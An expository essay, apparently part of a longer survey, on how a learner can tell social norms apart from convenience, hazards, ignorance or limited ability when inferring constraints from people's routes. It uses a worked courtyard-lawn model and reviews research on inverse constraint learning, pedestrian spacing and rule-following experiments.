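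The initials stand for Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, whose conditions describe the best solution to a problem with limits. The best solution stays within every limit, and any small change that would improve it would break one. A limit can affect the solution only if the solution lies exactly on it, and it can push the solution only towards the permitted side. Papadimitriou and Li (2023) had used the same conditions to infer simpler constraints in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*.

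Someone walks along the inner edge of the pavement, beside the kerb, even though she would arrive sooner by crossing onto the grass. Something at the kerb must be stopping her. On a straight stretch that leads directly to her goal, moving sideways would gain her nothing, so staying on course there is not evidence of a limit.

Counterfactual KKT first trains a network to predict how each action changes the robot's state. It then randomly alters the actions in a 24-step stretch of a demonstration to make 64 new versions, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the versions predicted to earn more reward than the original, counting what the robot could earn afterwards. An expert would presumably have chosen one of these versions if it had been allowed, so a second network learns to classify them as forbidden. The KKT conditions help this network treat the demonstrations as permitted and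 place the boundary between permitted and forbidden where it would explain the demonstrations.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every trajectory kept this way breaks the constraint somewhere if the expert is perfectly optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition is likely to hold in practice. Still, when they checked the kept trajectories against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent contained a violation.

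On four simulated mazes, Counterfactual KKT inferred the forbidden area more accurately than two earlier methods, ICSDICE and SMODICE, which also had access to demonstrations that might break the constraint. The score was the overlap between the inferred and real forbidden areas divided by the total area they covered. It averaged 0.707 for Counterfactual KKT, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE. On the five robot tasks, policies trained with Counterfactual KKT's constraints committed between 34.6 and 96.8 per cent fewer violations than those trained with ICSDICE's. SMODICE had fewer violations than Counterfactual KKT on one task, but earned much less reward there.

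The two halves of the method err in opposite directions when used alone. With only the imagined improvements, the network classified every movement in the test data as forbidden on all five tasks. With only the KKT conditions, it was too permissive on four of the five. So a learner that considered only the advantages people passed up could conclude that everything is forbidden.

With Counterfactual KKT, a learner doesn't have to know in advance how the demonstrator moves, but it still has to know what the demonstrator wants. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the demonstrator's true reward with a learned estimate, violations rose on all five tasks. They then reduced the violations by training the estimate to match how the true reward changes with each small change in behaviour, but a learner with this information would hardly need the estimate.

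### Dry grass and muddy grass

The courtyard needs only a two-route version of the rule that Scobee and Sastry use. Let the probability that someone takes the pavement be

P(pavement) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1 × (grass cost − pavement cost)))

with costs in metres of easy walking. If the costs are equal, half the people take each route, and every 10 metres of advantage multiplies the odds of a route by about 2.7. The two ways round the lawn count as one option here. The norm adds 50 metres to the cost of the grass, so it discourages crossing without making it impossible, and the model can cope with the occasional person who crosses. The figures are invented, but the pattern they show doesn't depend on the exact values.

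On a dry day with no norm, the grass costs 50 and the pavement 70. The grass cost minus the pavement cost is −20, so the probability of taking the pavement is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. The norm raises the grass cost to 100, which makes the difference 30 and the probability 0.95. The calculation for the muddy day is the same, except that the grass costs 75 without the norm.

| Ground | Grass cost without norm | Grass cost with norm | P(pavement) without norm | P(pavement) with norm | Likelihood ratio for one walker on the pavement |
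|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.95 | About 8 to 1 |
| Muddy | 75 | 125 | 0.62 | 0.996 | About 1.6 to 1 |

Suppose the learner starts with odds of 1 to 4 that there is a norm. Seeing one person walk on the pavement on a dry day raises the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. Seeing one do so on a muddy day raises them only to 2 to 5, or 29 per cent. Between four and five muddy-day walkers would shift the odds as far as one dry-day walker if they chose independently, and it would take more if some were following the person in front.

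More people keep off the grass on muddy days than on dry ones, but their compliance is weaker evidence of a norm because many of them would avoid the mud anyway. A learner that only counted how many people kept off the grass would wrongly treat the muddy days as stronger evidence. It should instead compare how often people keep off the grass with how often they would if there were no norm. That difference is largest when walking around the grass is inconvenient, so a learner with limited time should watch the courtyard in dry weather and look for people in a hurry.

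Seeing somebody cross the grass is evidence against the norm, by about 19 to 1 on a dry day and 93 to 1 on a muddy one. The second figure is so high because, under the model, only 4 people in 1,000 would cross muddy grass if there were a norm against it. I would not put much weight on that figure, since one distracted visitor, or one Fellow with permission, could easily account for the sighting.

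The ratios compare a norm only with plain convenience. They would be exactly the same if people avoided the grass because hidden thorns made crossing it as unappealing as walking an extra 50 metres.

### Pedestrians who walk round groups

Real pedestrians pose a similar puzzle when they walk round a group of people instead of through it. In *Proxemics and Permeability of the Pedestrian Group*, Albeaik, Alsallum and Alrished (2025) used video recordings from public places to study whether a group that walks together has its own space that others respect. They drew two zones around each group, the tightest outline that contained all its members and a circle that reached from the group's centre to its farthest member. They report that outsiders respected these zones in 93 per cent of cases in one set of recordings (59 groups) and 91 per cent in another (206 groups).

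These percentages leave out cases where the group's own movements brought the outsider in, where the group was forming or breaking up, or where two groups met. If we count every entry, someone entered the zones of 9 of the 59 groups (15 per cent) and 48 of the 206 (23 per cent). Leaving some of these cases out is reasonable, because a person whom a group overtakes hasn't broken any norm. But the high figures then partly reflect the researchers' judgement about who was responsible.

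To infer norms from their figures, Albeaik and colleagues assume that a behaviour is a social norm if people usually do it even though an alternative is possible and perhaps better, and that it is unacceptable if people rarely do it even when it would be the best option. This reasoning relies on people accepting extra inconvenience, but the researchers never measure that inconvenience. They don't estimate how much farther people walked to get round a group, or how often people would have walked through it if they had cared only about avoiding collisions. They also set aside crowd density, visibility and the physical layout.

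Avoiding collisions could explain much of the behaviour by itself. The gap between two companions is often narrow and changes as they walk, and going round them may take only a step or two. In that case, as with the muddy lawn, most people would go round with or without a norm. Suppose that 93 per cent of people would stay out if there were a norm, and 85 per cent if they were only avoiding collisions. Seeing one person stay out would then favour the norm by only 1.1 to 1. The 85 per cent is made up, but the study has no figure to replace it.

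Laboratory experiments can separate the two explanations better because they can keep the gap the same while changing who stands beside it. Tomono, Makino and colleagues (2019), in *How Does a Walker Pass Between Two People Standing in Different Configurations?*, asked ten men to walk between two box-shaped frames set 50 to 80 centimetres apart. The frames were either empty or had a person standing still inside each one. The participants turned their shoulders significantly more when the two people faced each other than when the frames were empty.

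Tomono and colleagues were improving on an earlier experiment. In that experiment, walkers began to turn their shoulders when a gap between two people was less than 1.7 times their shoulder width, compared with 1.3 times for a gap between two poles. For someone with shoulders 39 centimetres wide, that is 66 centimetres for people and 51 for poles. But a gap between two bodies is wider at some heights than at others, so the difference might have come from the shape of the gap, a problem the frames removed.

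Makino, Matsui and colleagues (2026), in *Left or right?*, removed the risk of collision by using figures on a screen. Three figures stood in a row with two equally wide gaps between them, and 92 people chose which gap they would rather walk through. The share who chose the right-hand gap varied from 15 to 89 per cent, depending on which way the figures were facing. People tended to prefer a gap between figures standing back to back over one between figures facing each other.

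Some of this preference may come from how wide a gap looks rather than from a wish to avoid intruding on a conversation. When another 91 people saw the same figures and chose the gap that looked wider, the way each pair faced had a similar effect on their answers.

Together, the experiments suggest that people leave more room around others than the size of the gap requires. This partly supports the pedestrian study's assumption, but extra room isn't necessarily evidence of a norm. Walkers might leave it because a person, unlike an empty frame, could step forward, or because they dislike being close to strangers, even if nobody would object. The experiments also don't show how many of the pedestrians in the recordings would have gone round even without a norm. A count would be better evidence if it included only groups whose members were far enough apart for someone to pass between them comfortably,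 in places where going round took many extra steps.

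## Detours without a rule, and rules without a detour

A learner that compares people's routes with a no-rule baseline can go wrong in two ways. People may take a longer route than the baseline predicts even though no norm requires it, because the learner's model leaves out something that matters to them. Or a norm may exist without lengthening anyone's route, because the easiest route already follows it.

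### Thorns worth 50 metres

In the courtyard choice model, thorns that people would walk an extra 50 metres to avoid affect their routes as much as a norm worth 50 metres. Any mixture that adds up to 50 metres, such as thorns worth 25 and a norm worth 25, has the same effect, because people's choices depend only on the sum of the two.

By watching more people, the learner could better estimate the combined effect of thorns and a norm. If 5 per cent of dry-day walkers cross the grass, the odds of taking the pavement are 19 to 1, which in the model means that walkers treat the grass as if it were about 30 metres longer than the pavement. With neither thorns nor a norm, they would treat it as 20 metres shorter, so together the two must add the equivalent of about 50 metres. After 10,000 walkers the learner could estimate this total to within about a metre, but it still wouldn't know how much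 of it came from thorns.

Hidden physical drawbacks also make a detour weaker evidence of a norm. Earlier, one dry-day walker on the pavement raised the probability of a norm from 20 to 67 per cent, but the only rival explanation was convenience. Suppose the learner now gives a norm and hidden thorns a probability of 20 per cent each, leaving 60 per cent for a harmless lawn with no norm. After one walker, the norm and the thorns each have a probability of 42 per cent. After five walkers who choose independently, each has a probability of almost exactly 50 per cent, and more such walkers would not change this.

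What the learner knows about lawns in general therefore matters a great deal. If one lawn in five has a ban and only one in a hundred has hidden thorns, a learner that sees people avoid the grass can reasonably favour a ban over thorns by 20 to 1. But those odds come entirely from other lawns. To find out which explanation is true of this one, somebody would have to change the ban without changing the ground, for instance by opening the lawn to everyone for a day.

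### Shortcuts that people haven't seen

People also go the long way round because they don't know of a shorter one. Suppose a tall hedge surrounds the lawn, with a gap near each door, and each door's porch hides the nearer gap from anyone coming out. A visitor sees only hedge, so she walks 70 metres on the pavement and notices the other gap as she arrives, too late to shorten her walk. A learner with a plan of the courtyard sees a route of little more than 50 metres and concludes that she went almost 20 metres out of her way, although she took the shortest route she knew of.

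Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) study demonstrators of this kind in *Inferring Obstacles and Path Validity from Visibility-Constrained Demonstrations*. An earlier method by three of them, Chou, Berenson and Ozay, assumed that the demonstrator knew every route. Here, the demonstrator can see in every direction but not through obstacles. It plans the shortest path around the obstacles it has seen so far, and replans when more of its surroundings come into view. Its path may be much longer than necessary, and may even double back, although each decision was the best available at the time.

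To test a possible layout of obstacles, the method works out what the demonstrator would have seen by each turn in the recorded path. The layout is consistent with the demonstration if, at every turn, the demonstrator's next step begins the shortest route given what they would have seen. To check whether a new path is blocked, the method searches for a consistent layout that leaves the path clear. If it proves that none exists, the path must be blocked.

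A single demonstration is consistent with many obstacle layouts. Knuth and colleagues tested their method in a simulated house, with 100 new paths in each of 50 runs. On average, it ruled out 64 paths, classed 14 as possibly clear and left 22 undecided. Fewer than 5 of the 14 were clear. Because the method explains detours only by obstacles, it would have to represent a ban on crossing a lawn as a wall.

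A learner should ask whether the person knew of the shortcut before counting a detour as evidence of a norm. In the hedged courtyard, a first-time visitor's route is almost no evidence. The route of someone who has passed both gaps every day for a year and still goes round is much better evidence, though she may also know about the thorns. Knuth and colleagues make a similar allowance in another experiment, where a scouting robot makes two trips in a row and they assume that on the second trip it remembers what it saw on the first.

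### Avoiding what one could not escape

Even people who know their surroundings perfectly may avoid places where there is no obstacle and no norm applies. For example, a driver on ice brakes long before the junction. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the constraint inverse constraint learning recovers from such behaviour is generally not the thing the driver wants to avoid.

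They distinguish two sets of states, where a state can include speed and heading as well as position. The failure set, F, contains the states in which the failure has already happened, such as a car touching a tree. A state is safe if some way of steering keeps the car out of F forever, whatever disturbances, such as wind or poor grip, occur. The backward reachable tube, BRT(F), contains every other state, where the worst disturbances make failure inevitable. A car 5 metres from a tree and heading for it at speed is probably in the tube, while a parked car in the same place is not.

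Their lemma compares two experts with the same goal, one who must avoid F and one who must avoid the whole tube. The best behaviour is the same for both. An expert who entered the tube would end up in F, so reliably avoiding F requires avoiding the tube, and avoiding the tube is enough to avoid F because F is part of it. The learner therefore can't tell from good demonstrations which rule the expert was following.

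The theorem states what an ideal learner would infer:

- The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that seeks reward but also varies its behaviour, so that it visits every state at least occasionally.
- For each state *s*, it compares how often its own policy and the expert go there, using the score log(*ρ*ₗ(*s*)/*ρ*ₑ(*s*)), where *ρ*ₗ and *ρ*ₑ are the learner's and the expert's frequencies.
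- The expert never enters the tube, so *ρ*ₑ is zero there and the score is infinite.
- The theorem assumes that the expert varies its behaviour too and sometimes visits every state outside the tube, so the score is finite everywhere else.

If the learner forbids the states with infinite scores, it forbids exactly the tube. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that real experts rarely visit every safe state and suggest pooling demonstrations of many tasks. Without enough variety of tasks, the learner would also forbid safe states that nobody had a reason to visit.

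The test used two simulated cars that had to get past a round obstacle. Both rolled forward at a speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The more agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, enough to back away from the obstacle against the disturbance. The other could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could barely cancel its own forward motion. The agile car could also turn about twice as fast. The demonstrators were trained programs that knew where the obstacle was, and the learner saw about 200 demonstrations from each car.

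The constraints the learner inferred resembled the tubes that Qadri and colleagues had computed separately. The forbidden region nearly matched the obstacle for the agile car but was noticeably larger for the less agile one, although the obstacle was the same. Earlier experiments had mostly used agile systems, which may be why people thought the method recovered the true constraint.

A learned constraint therefore depends partly on the demonstrator's abilities. A constraint learned from an agile car works for a clumsier one, which can add the margin it needs. But an agile car that learned from a clumsier one would avoid places it could use safely. A constraint learned from a moderately agile car would also make a clumsier one too cautious, because the clumsier car would add its own safety margin to one already included in the constraint. Similarly, a robot that learned from cyclists might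 stay further from the edge of a pond than anyone on foot needs to, because it treats the extra metre as forbidden.

Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid. They didn't test this, but it should remove the safety margins. It would not distinguish a norm from a hazard that affects everyone. For example, pedestrians, cyclists and robots might all avoid the lawn because of the thorns.

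### Two cars at a blind bend

For limits that do depend on ability, comparing demonstrators gives a practical test. Suppose cars approach a bend where drivers can see 40 metres ahead, and something may be standing in the road just out of sight. A car that brakes at *a* metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop from a speed of *v*. The fastest speed from which it can stop within *d* metres is therefore

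*v* = √(2*ad*)

With *d* = 40, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time from speeds up to √400 = 20 m/s, and one that brakes at 8 m/s² from up to √640, or about 25 m/s. This ignores drivers' reaction time. At 22 m/s with an obstacle 40 metres ahead, the first car is in the backward reachable tube and the second is not.

A learner that watched only the first car would see that it never went faster than 20 m/s (72 km/h), just as if it were obeying a speed limit. If the second car reaches about 25 m/s in the same place, the first car's weaker brakes are a much better explanation than a limit of 20 m/s. If both cars keep to 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the brakes explain very little, because at that speed the first car could stop in about 20 metres and the second in about 12, well within the distance their drivers can see.

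Both cars may drive at the same speed because of a rule, or because of something else that affects them equally, such as a rough road or a bend too tight for either car's tyres. The learner could check for these causes by comparing cars with different suspension or tyres, but it can only check causes it thinks of.

Speeds that depend on the brakes don't prove that there's no rule, either. A limit of 30 m/s would have no effect on either car. A rule might even require drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and drivers who obeyed it would go at exactly the speeds that physics predicts.

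Reaction time makes the test harder. If drivers take one second to react, they cover *v* more metres before they brake, and the gap between the cars shrinks:

| Braking | Fastest safe speed with no reaction time | Fastest safe speed with a one-second reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 20.0 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25.3 m/s | 18.5 m/s |

The first car's limit is now only 1.6 m/s above the 14 m/s a rule would allow, so a slightly cautious driver could drive at 14 m/s without any rule. The second car is more informative because its driver gives up 4.5 m/s by keeping to 14.

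### Rules built into the surroundings

A norm can also be in force without making anyone take a detour. If both courtyard doors opened onto the same side of the lawn, the pavement would be the shortest route between them, and a ban on crossing the grass would change nobody's path. Compliance would be easy there by accident, but in other places somebody has designed the layout to make it easy.

Latour (2004), in the magazine *Domus*, gives the example of a speed bump near a school. Drivers slow down because the bump would jolt the car. If the learner includes the bump in its baseline, it predicts slow driving and needs no norm to explain the speeds it observes. But the road may well have a speed limit, which the bump is there to enforce. A delivery vehicle that learned only to avoid jolts might drive past the school at full speed if its suspension were good enough.

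If the baseline leaves out the bump, the learner makes the opposite mistake. Slow driving then seems to waste time, so the learner infers that drivers are following a norm when they may only be protecting their suspension. It seems better to include the bump in the baseline and look at how people drive between bumps. Those who speed up after each bump are probably responding to the bumps, while those who stay slow throughout may be following a speed limit, or may just find it tiresome to keep braking.

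The bump is also evidence, because somebody went to the trouble of building it. But a learner should be careful about reading intentions into structures. Latour also discusses the bridges over New York's parkways, which are so low that trucks and buses still hit them, and asks what it means to say that they embody a political intention.

Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, describes how engineers can transfer enforcement of a rule to a device. His car flashed a light and sounded an alarm until the driver fastened the seat belt, and one morning he held out for twenty seconds before giving in. Other drivers might buckle up out of habit before the alarm began, and an engineer could wire the ignition so that the car wouldn't start without the belt. In each case, a police officer outside would see a moving car with a belted driver. The officer could tell the cases apart only if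 the device failed or somebody disabled it, as Latour later asked a mechanic to do.

Devices can also produce regularities in behavior. Latour describes doors whose strong springs slam them shut behind each person. Regular users learn to keep their distance from one another when passing through, while newcomers follow too closely and hurt their noses. A learner that saw only the regular users might conclude that politeness required the spacing.

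### Barriers that are easy to cross

A wall round the lawn would keep people off whether or not they accepted a ban, but people could easily step over a rope at ankle height. If each step over the rope took as much effort as walking 2 metres, crossing the diagonal and stepping over twice would be like walking 54 metres instead of 50. In the courtyard choice model, this extra effort raises the share of people on the pavement only from 12 to 17 per cent. If nearly everyone starts going round on the day the rope appears, the effort of stepping over it can't be the reason.

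*The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) reports a study with Julian Jara-Ettinger of how people interpret objects such as a hat on a chair, a rope a few inches above the grass, or a plastic chair that reserves a parking space. Each is easy to move or step over, so it keeps people away only if they realise that somebody put it there on purpose and are willing to go along with what that person wants.

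Their model has an enforcer, who can put boulders in front of either of two doors and then leaves, and a decider, who arrives later and picks a door. A decider who thinks that the boulders are natural weighs only the reward behind each door against the effort of getting through. One who knows that somebody placed them adds a third term:

utility = reward − physical cost + *φ* × (probability that the enforcer wants this choice)

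Here *φ* measures how much the decider cares about the enforcer's wishes. It is zero for someone who is indifferent and negative for someone who would rather defy them. The decider estimates the probability by asking why anyone would have taken the trouble to move the boulders.

Suppose door B is worth 3 points more than door A, and each boulder in front of a door takes 1 point off its value. If the decider thinks the boulders are natural, the enforcer needs four to make A the better choice. Now let *φ* be 10, and suppose that a single boulder in front of B makes the decider 90 per cent sure that the enforcer wants people to use A. Door A gains 9 points. Door B gains 1 from the remaining 10 per cent and loses 1 for the boulder, so A is now worth 6 points more than B and the decider takes it. In the simulations, an enforcer who expected this reasoning placed one boulder however much the decider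 wanted door B, while an enforcer who didn't expect it placed more boulders as the decider's preference grew.

The first experiment tested whether people reason in this way. Eighty Americans saw maps on which a farmer had put one, two or three boulders in front of some pomegranate trees to protect them from hikers. Half learned that hikers would think the boulders were natural. These participants took more boulders to mean that the farmer expected hikers to want the fruit more. The other half learned that hikers would know that a farmer had placed the boulders. They inferred from a single boulder that the farmer expected hikers to cooperate even if they wanted the fruit, and from three boulders that the farmer expected less cooperation. The model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the participants' judgements. Removing the hikers' extra effort from the model lowered the correlation to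 0.29, while removing the farmer's own effort lowered it only to 0.91.

Other experiments used pictures of doors. In one, 72.5 per cent of 80 participants thought an object standing in a doorway was more likely to be a message than the same object beside a door. In further experiments, participants were asked what the message was. They included 133 adults from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon.

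| Participants and objects | Said to keep out, object in the doorway | Said to keep out, object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, objects with no customary meaning, such as a plant or a pile of books | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Tsimane', objects with no customary meaning | 85.7% | 30.1% |
| Americans, customary barriers such as a traffic cone | 100% | 93.3% |

The 60 per cent is not reliably different from chance. A small obstruction therefore conveyed a prohibition when people had no convention to go by, but mattered much less when the object was already a familiar sign. New signs can also form quickly. After participants had interpreted an object in a doorway and heard that they were right, 67.5 per cent thought that a mere picture of it on another door also meant "keep out", compared with 43.8 per cent when the picture showed a different object.

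These answers probably overstate how readily people find messages in objects. In the question about the doors, Americans were told that someone was trying to tell them something and were offered only two possible meanings. Nobody had to walk through a real door. Lopez-Brau also notes that the model assumes somebody placed the object deliberately. A football in front of a door may have rolled there, and a delivery bag is not left there to keep people out.

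When people in the courtyard walk round a rope they could easily step over, a learner has good evidence that they take the rope as a message. But the message may be a warning. In one of Lopez-Brau's examples, a small rope keeps pedestrians away from a construction site, and a gardener might put one round a lawn full of thorns. The rope may also express one person's wish, like a broom that a cleaner leaves across a doorway. The rope becomes evidence of a norm when other people in the group treat stepping over it as a fault.

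### When the shortcut no longer occurs to people

So far, a norm has been a penalty that people weigh against distance. Some ecological psychologists, who follow Gibson's approach to perception, hold instead that growing up in a community trains people to look for some affordances and ignore others. An office table may be easy to climb on, but people at work don't look for a way up or have to remind themselves of a rule against it. Similarly, people who have used the courtyard for years may no longer see the lawn as a way across.

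*Navigating the normativity of behaviour settings* (Di Rienzo, Myin and van Dijk, 2024) explores the view that norms exist in practices and places and don't need to be represented in people's heads. Di Rienzo spent three weeks observing a laboratory where researchers trained people to control a virtual artificial hand. Everyone left their jackets and bags at the same table, which stood out of the way behind a screen, with no chair and plenty of open space underneath. A researcher's jacket was already there, and at the first session he told a participant to use the table too. Convenience, example and instruction all favoured the same spot, so we can't tell from where people left their bags which of the three mattered. Di Rienzo and colleagues aimed to describe how such arrangements work together, and didn't test what people would have done without the instruction.

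Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016), in *Are affordances normative?*, separate affordances from norms more sharply. They argue that affordances in themselves have no standard of correctness, and that using one can be right or wrong only by the standards of a social practice. On this view, the lawn affords walking to anyone with the right body, and stepping on it is a mistake only where people have a norm against it.

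A learner can accept that norms shape perception and still distinguish norms from convenience if it defines convenience by what people's bodies can do on the ground in question, rather than by which routes people seem to consider. Someone who has completely absorbed a norm may cross the courtyard without hesitating or glancing at the grass, and may explain only that this is the way to the other door.

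The choice model can include people who never think of crossing the grass. Suppose they make up 94.6 per cent of walkers, and the rest choose by effort alone. On a dry day, 12 per cent of the rest also take the pavement, which brings the total to 95 per cent. The total would be the same if everyone treated breaking the norm as equivalent to walking an extra 50 metres. On a muddy day, about 20 walkers in 1,000 would cross in the first version, compared with 4 in 1,000 in the second. With enough muddy days, the learner could tell which version fits better. It still couldn't determine why most people never thought of crossing. They might have absorbed a norm, kept a habit from when builders fenced off the lawn, or never noticed the gap in the hedge.

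## Raising the cost and seeing who still complies

People who keep off the lawn when going round adds only 20 metres may not care much either way. A learner can find out more by recording how many people change their route, and at what point, as the detour takes more effort or the shortcut takes less.

Suppose a diversion on a dry day lengthens the paved route from 70 to 100 metres, while the route across the grass is still 50. In the courtyard choice model, walkers with no norm would now save 50 metres by crossing, and only 0.7 per cent of them would stay on the pavement. With a norm that deters walkers from the grass as much as an extra 50 metres would, both routes would count as 100 metres, so half the walkers would take each. The last column of the table shows the population, from the earlier comparison, in which most people never think of crossing.

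| Length of the paved way | On the pavement, no norm | On the pavement, norm worth 50 metres | On the pavement, most never think of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| 80 m | 5% | 88% | 95% |
| 100 m | 0.7% | 50% | 95% |
| 120 m | 0.1% | 12% | 95% |

At 70 metres, the last two columns are the same. At 100 metres, a few dozen walkers would be enough to tell them apart.

Half the walkers switch at a pavement length of 50 metres without the norm and 100 metres with it. The 50-metre difference is the penalty people attach to crossing. To measure it, the learner needs to see choices at more than one length, because it must also learn how sensitive people are to distance. If people were three times as sensitive as the model assumes, a penalty of only 30 metres would also keep 95 per cent of them on the 70-metre pavement. But at 100 metres, only about 1 in 400 of these more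 sensitive walkers would stay on it, instead of half.

Lengthening the pavement route also changes how much the learner can infer from a single walker. Someone who takes the pavement when it is 100 metres long is about 75 times as probable with the norm as without it, compared with 8 times at 70 metres. Someone who crosses is now only weak evidence against the norm, at 2 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, because in the model many people who respect the norm still cross when the pavement is this long.

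The test measures the size of the penalty but doesn't show whether people are respecting a norm or avoiding hidden thorns. *NormGym* (2026), which tests learners in simulated communities, likewise uses compliance only to narrow down which norms a community might have.

### What people give up for a rule they know

In the laboratory, an experimenter can state a rule to some people but not to others, while keeping the cost of following it the same. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, devised a task for this. Each participant moves a stick figure across a screen past five red traffic lights, each of which turns green five seconds after the figure reaches it. The participant starts with €8 and loses €0.08 a second. Walking costs about €2 and waiting at every light costs another €2, so a person who always waits leaves with about €4 instead of €6. Nobody else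 gains or loses anything. The experimenters tell participants that the rule is to wait for green, but mention no punishment.

Of the participants who read this, 62.5 per cent waited at all five lights. For another 48 people, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov replaced the rule with a statement that the light would change after five seconds, and only 12.5 per cent waited the full time. Waiting at every light was therefore five times as likely with the stated rule as without it, and not doing so was a little over twice as likely without the rule. This measured no-rule baseline may not be entirely free of norms, since some people probably brought with them the custom of stopping at red lights. In *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018) dropped the lights and told people that the rule was to take the costlier of two actions. Choices were similar in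 five countries.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a version with a single light in experiments with 14,034 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. Each participant started with 20 money units, worth $1, and lost one every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and breaking the rule harmed nobody. Following it cost them about 48 per cent of what they could have earned, yet 55 to 70 per cent of them followed it.

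Some of this compliance was probably due to inattention. Compliance was 70.0 per cent among people who went straight to the task, but 57.8 per cent among those who first answered questions about what they would earn by following or breaking the rule. The questions may also have made people reconsider a rule they would otherwise have followed by default. Familiarity with traffic lights doesn't seem to explain much. In an abstract version, where the rule was to wait in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 59.7 per cent complied after answering similar questions.

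Gächter and colleagues also asked people who had not done the task how most others would judge breaking the rule, and 90 per cent thought that others would consider it socially inappropriate. A separate group guessed what percentage of participants had complied, and the median guess of 60 per cent was about right.

Other participants said whether they would follow the rule at different levels of disapproval. When no more than a fifth of people disapproved of breaking it, 35 per cent would follow it, compared with 56 per cent when more than four-fifths disapproved. About a fifth would follow it whatever others thought, and in a parallel test about a fifth would do so whatever others did. Their compliance doesn't fit Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, because it doesn't depend on expectations. These people would still keep off the grass in the courtyard, so a learner that looked only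 for conditional compliance would miss them.

In a second round of the task, 77 per cent of participants complied when they saw nobody else's choices, compared with 55 per cent when they watched six others break the rule. One rule-breaker in a group lowered compliance by about 8 percentage points, while seeing a group in which everyone obeyed made no reliable difference. In the courtyard, the first people to cross when the pavement gets longer may therefore lead others to cross too, and the learner would overestimate how much of the change was due to distance.

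In the last set of experiments, Gächter and colleagues added reasons to comply:

| Condition | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rule affects nobody else | 55% |
| Breaking it also cancels a $1 donation to the Red Cross | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

A person who waits keeps about 52 per cent of the maximum. A person who breaks the rule keeps an average of 90 per cent when the risk of punishment is 10 per cent, and 10 per cent when the risk is 90 per cent. Raising the risk therefore made following the rule more profitable than breaking it, but compliance rose by only 16 percentage points. The participants responded to incentives much less sharply than the walkers in the courtyard model do. If real walkers resemble the participants, the share on the pavement will fall gradually over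 a wide range of lengths, so the learner will need to try several. The comparison is loose because Gächter and colleagues varied the risk of punishment, not the wait.

In all these experiments except the 48-person comparison, the experimenters announced the rule. The results therefore show how much money people will give up to follow a rule they know about, not how an observer could discover one. Someone who watched the screens without reading the instructions would see most people lose money by waiting, and might reasonably suspect that the participants had misunderstood how the payments worked.

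*Reading the Room* (2026) put AI agents in a position closer to the observer's. The agents had to pick up a community's norm while its members also did pointless things that nobody enforced. When the pointless behaviour was made costly to copy, nearly all the models followed the norm less often too and became less accurate at the task, although the cost should have encouraged them to drop only the pointless behaviour. Imposing a cost on the learner is a different test from letting it watch demonstrators bear one, and it seems to help only a learner that can already tell which behaviour matters.

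### A gap in a fence

Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, studied a much longer detour at a car park in the Dutch city of Groningen. They put a temporary fence across the main entrance, with a gap of about 50 centimetres. A sign next to the gap prohibited entry and directed people to another entrance, a detour of 200 metres, or nearly two and a half minutes at an ordinary pace. A second sign prohibited locking bicycles to the fence. In one condition, four bicycles were locked to the fence, and in the other they stood a metre in front of it, visibly not locked to it.

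When the bicycles were parked as the second sign required, 27 per cent of 44 people stepped through the gap, compared with 82 per cent of 49 when they weren't. (A group counted as one person.) The length of the detour and any fixed physical drawback of the gap, such as the risk of tearing a coat, were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. But the bicycles stood in slightly different places, so the gap may not have been equally easy to reach.

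The sign demanding the detour was up in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have gone round without it. Some might have, because the fence itself discouraged entry. Keizer (2010) reports in *The spreading of disorder* that the researchers made the gap narrow enough to suggest that the entrance really was closed. A third condition with the fence and the gap but no prohibition would have given a baseline, although people would still have needed some way to learn about the other entrance.

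We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by applying the courtyard model's sensitivity to distance and assuming the gap takes no effort to use. The 73 per cent who made the detour in the first condition would imply a penalty of about 210 metres for using the gap, and the 18 per cent in the second a penalty of about 185. So a modest change in how much people cared about the sign could have produced a large change in behaviour, because the detour was close to the length at which people switch to the gap. With a 100-metre detour, behaviour might have been almost the same in both conditions.

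Wicherts and Bakker, in *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014), criticise this research for its confounding factors, possible observer bias, lack of a protocol for scoring behaviour, and failure to check whether observers agreed. They also argue that the statistics produce too many false positives, because the observations weren't independent and the researchers ran multiple tests and tested the data while still collecting it.

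Repeated testing seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 27 versus 82 per cent. Dependence between people's choices could matter more, because anyone who sees the person in front squeeze through the fence has a reason to follow. A few early choices could therefore influence much of the count.

The size of the effect is also doubtful. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, replicated and extended this research in 84 field experiments with 12,528 people across 33 neighbourhoods. Signs of disorder had a smaller absolute effect than researchers originally thought, and the effect varied with the neighbourhood and the individual. The fence experiment is reasonable evidence that compliance can change while the physical effort stays the same, but a learner shouldn't expect a change of 55 percentage points elsewhere.

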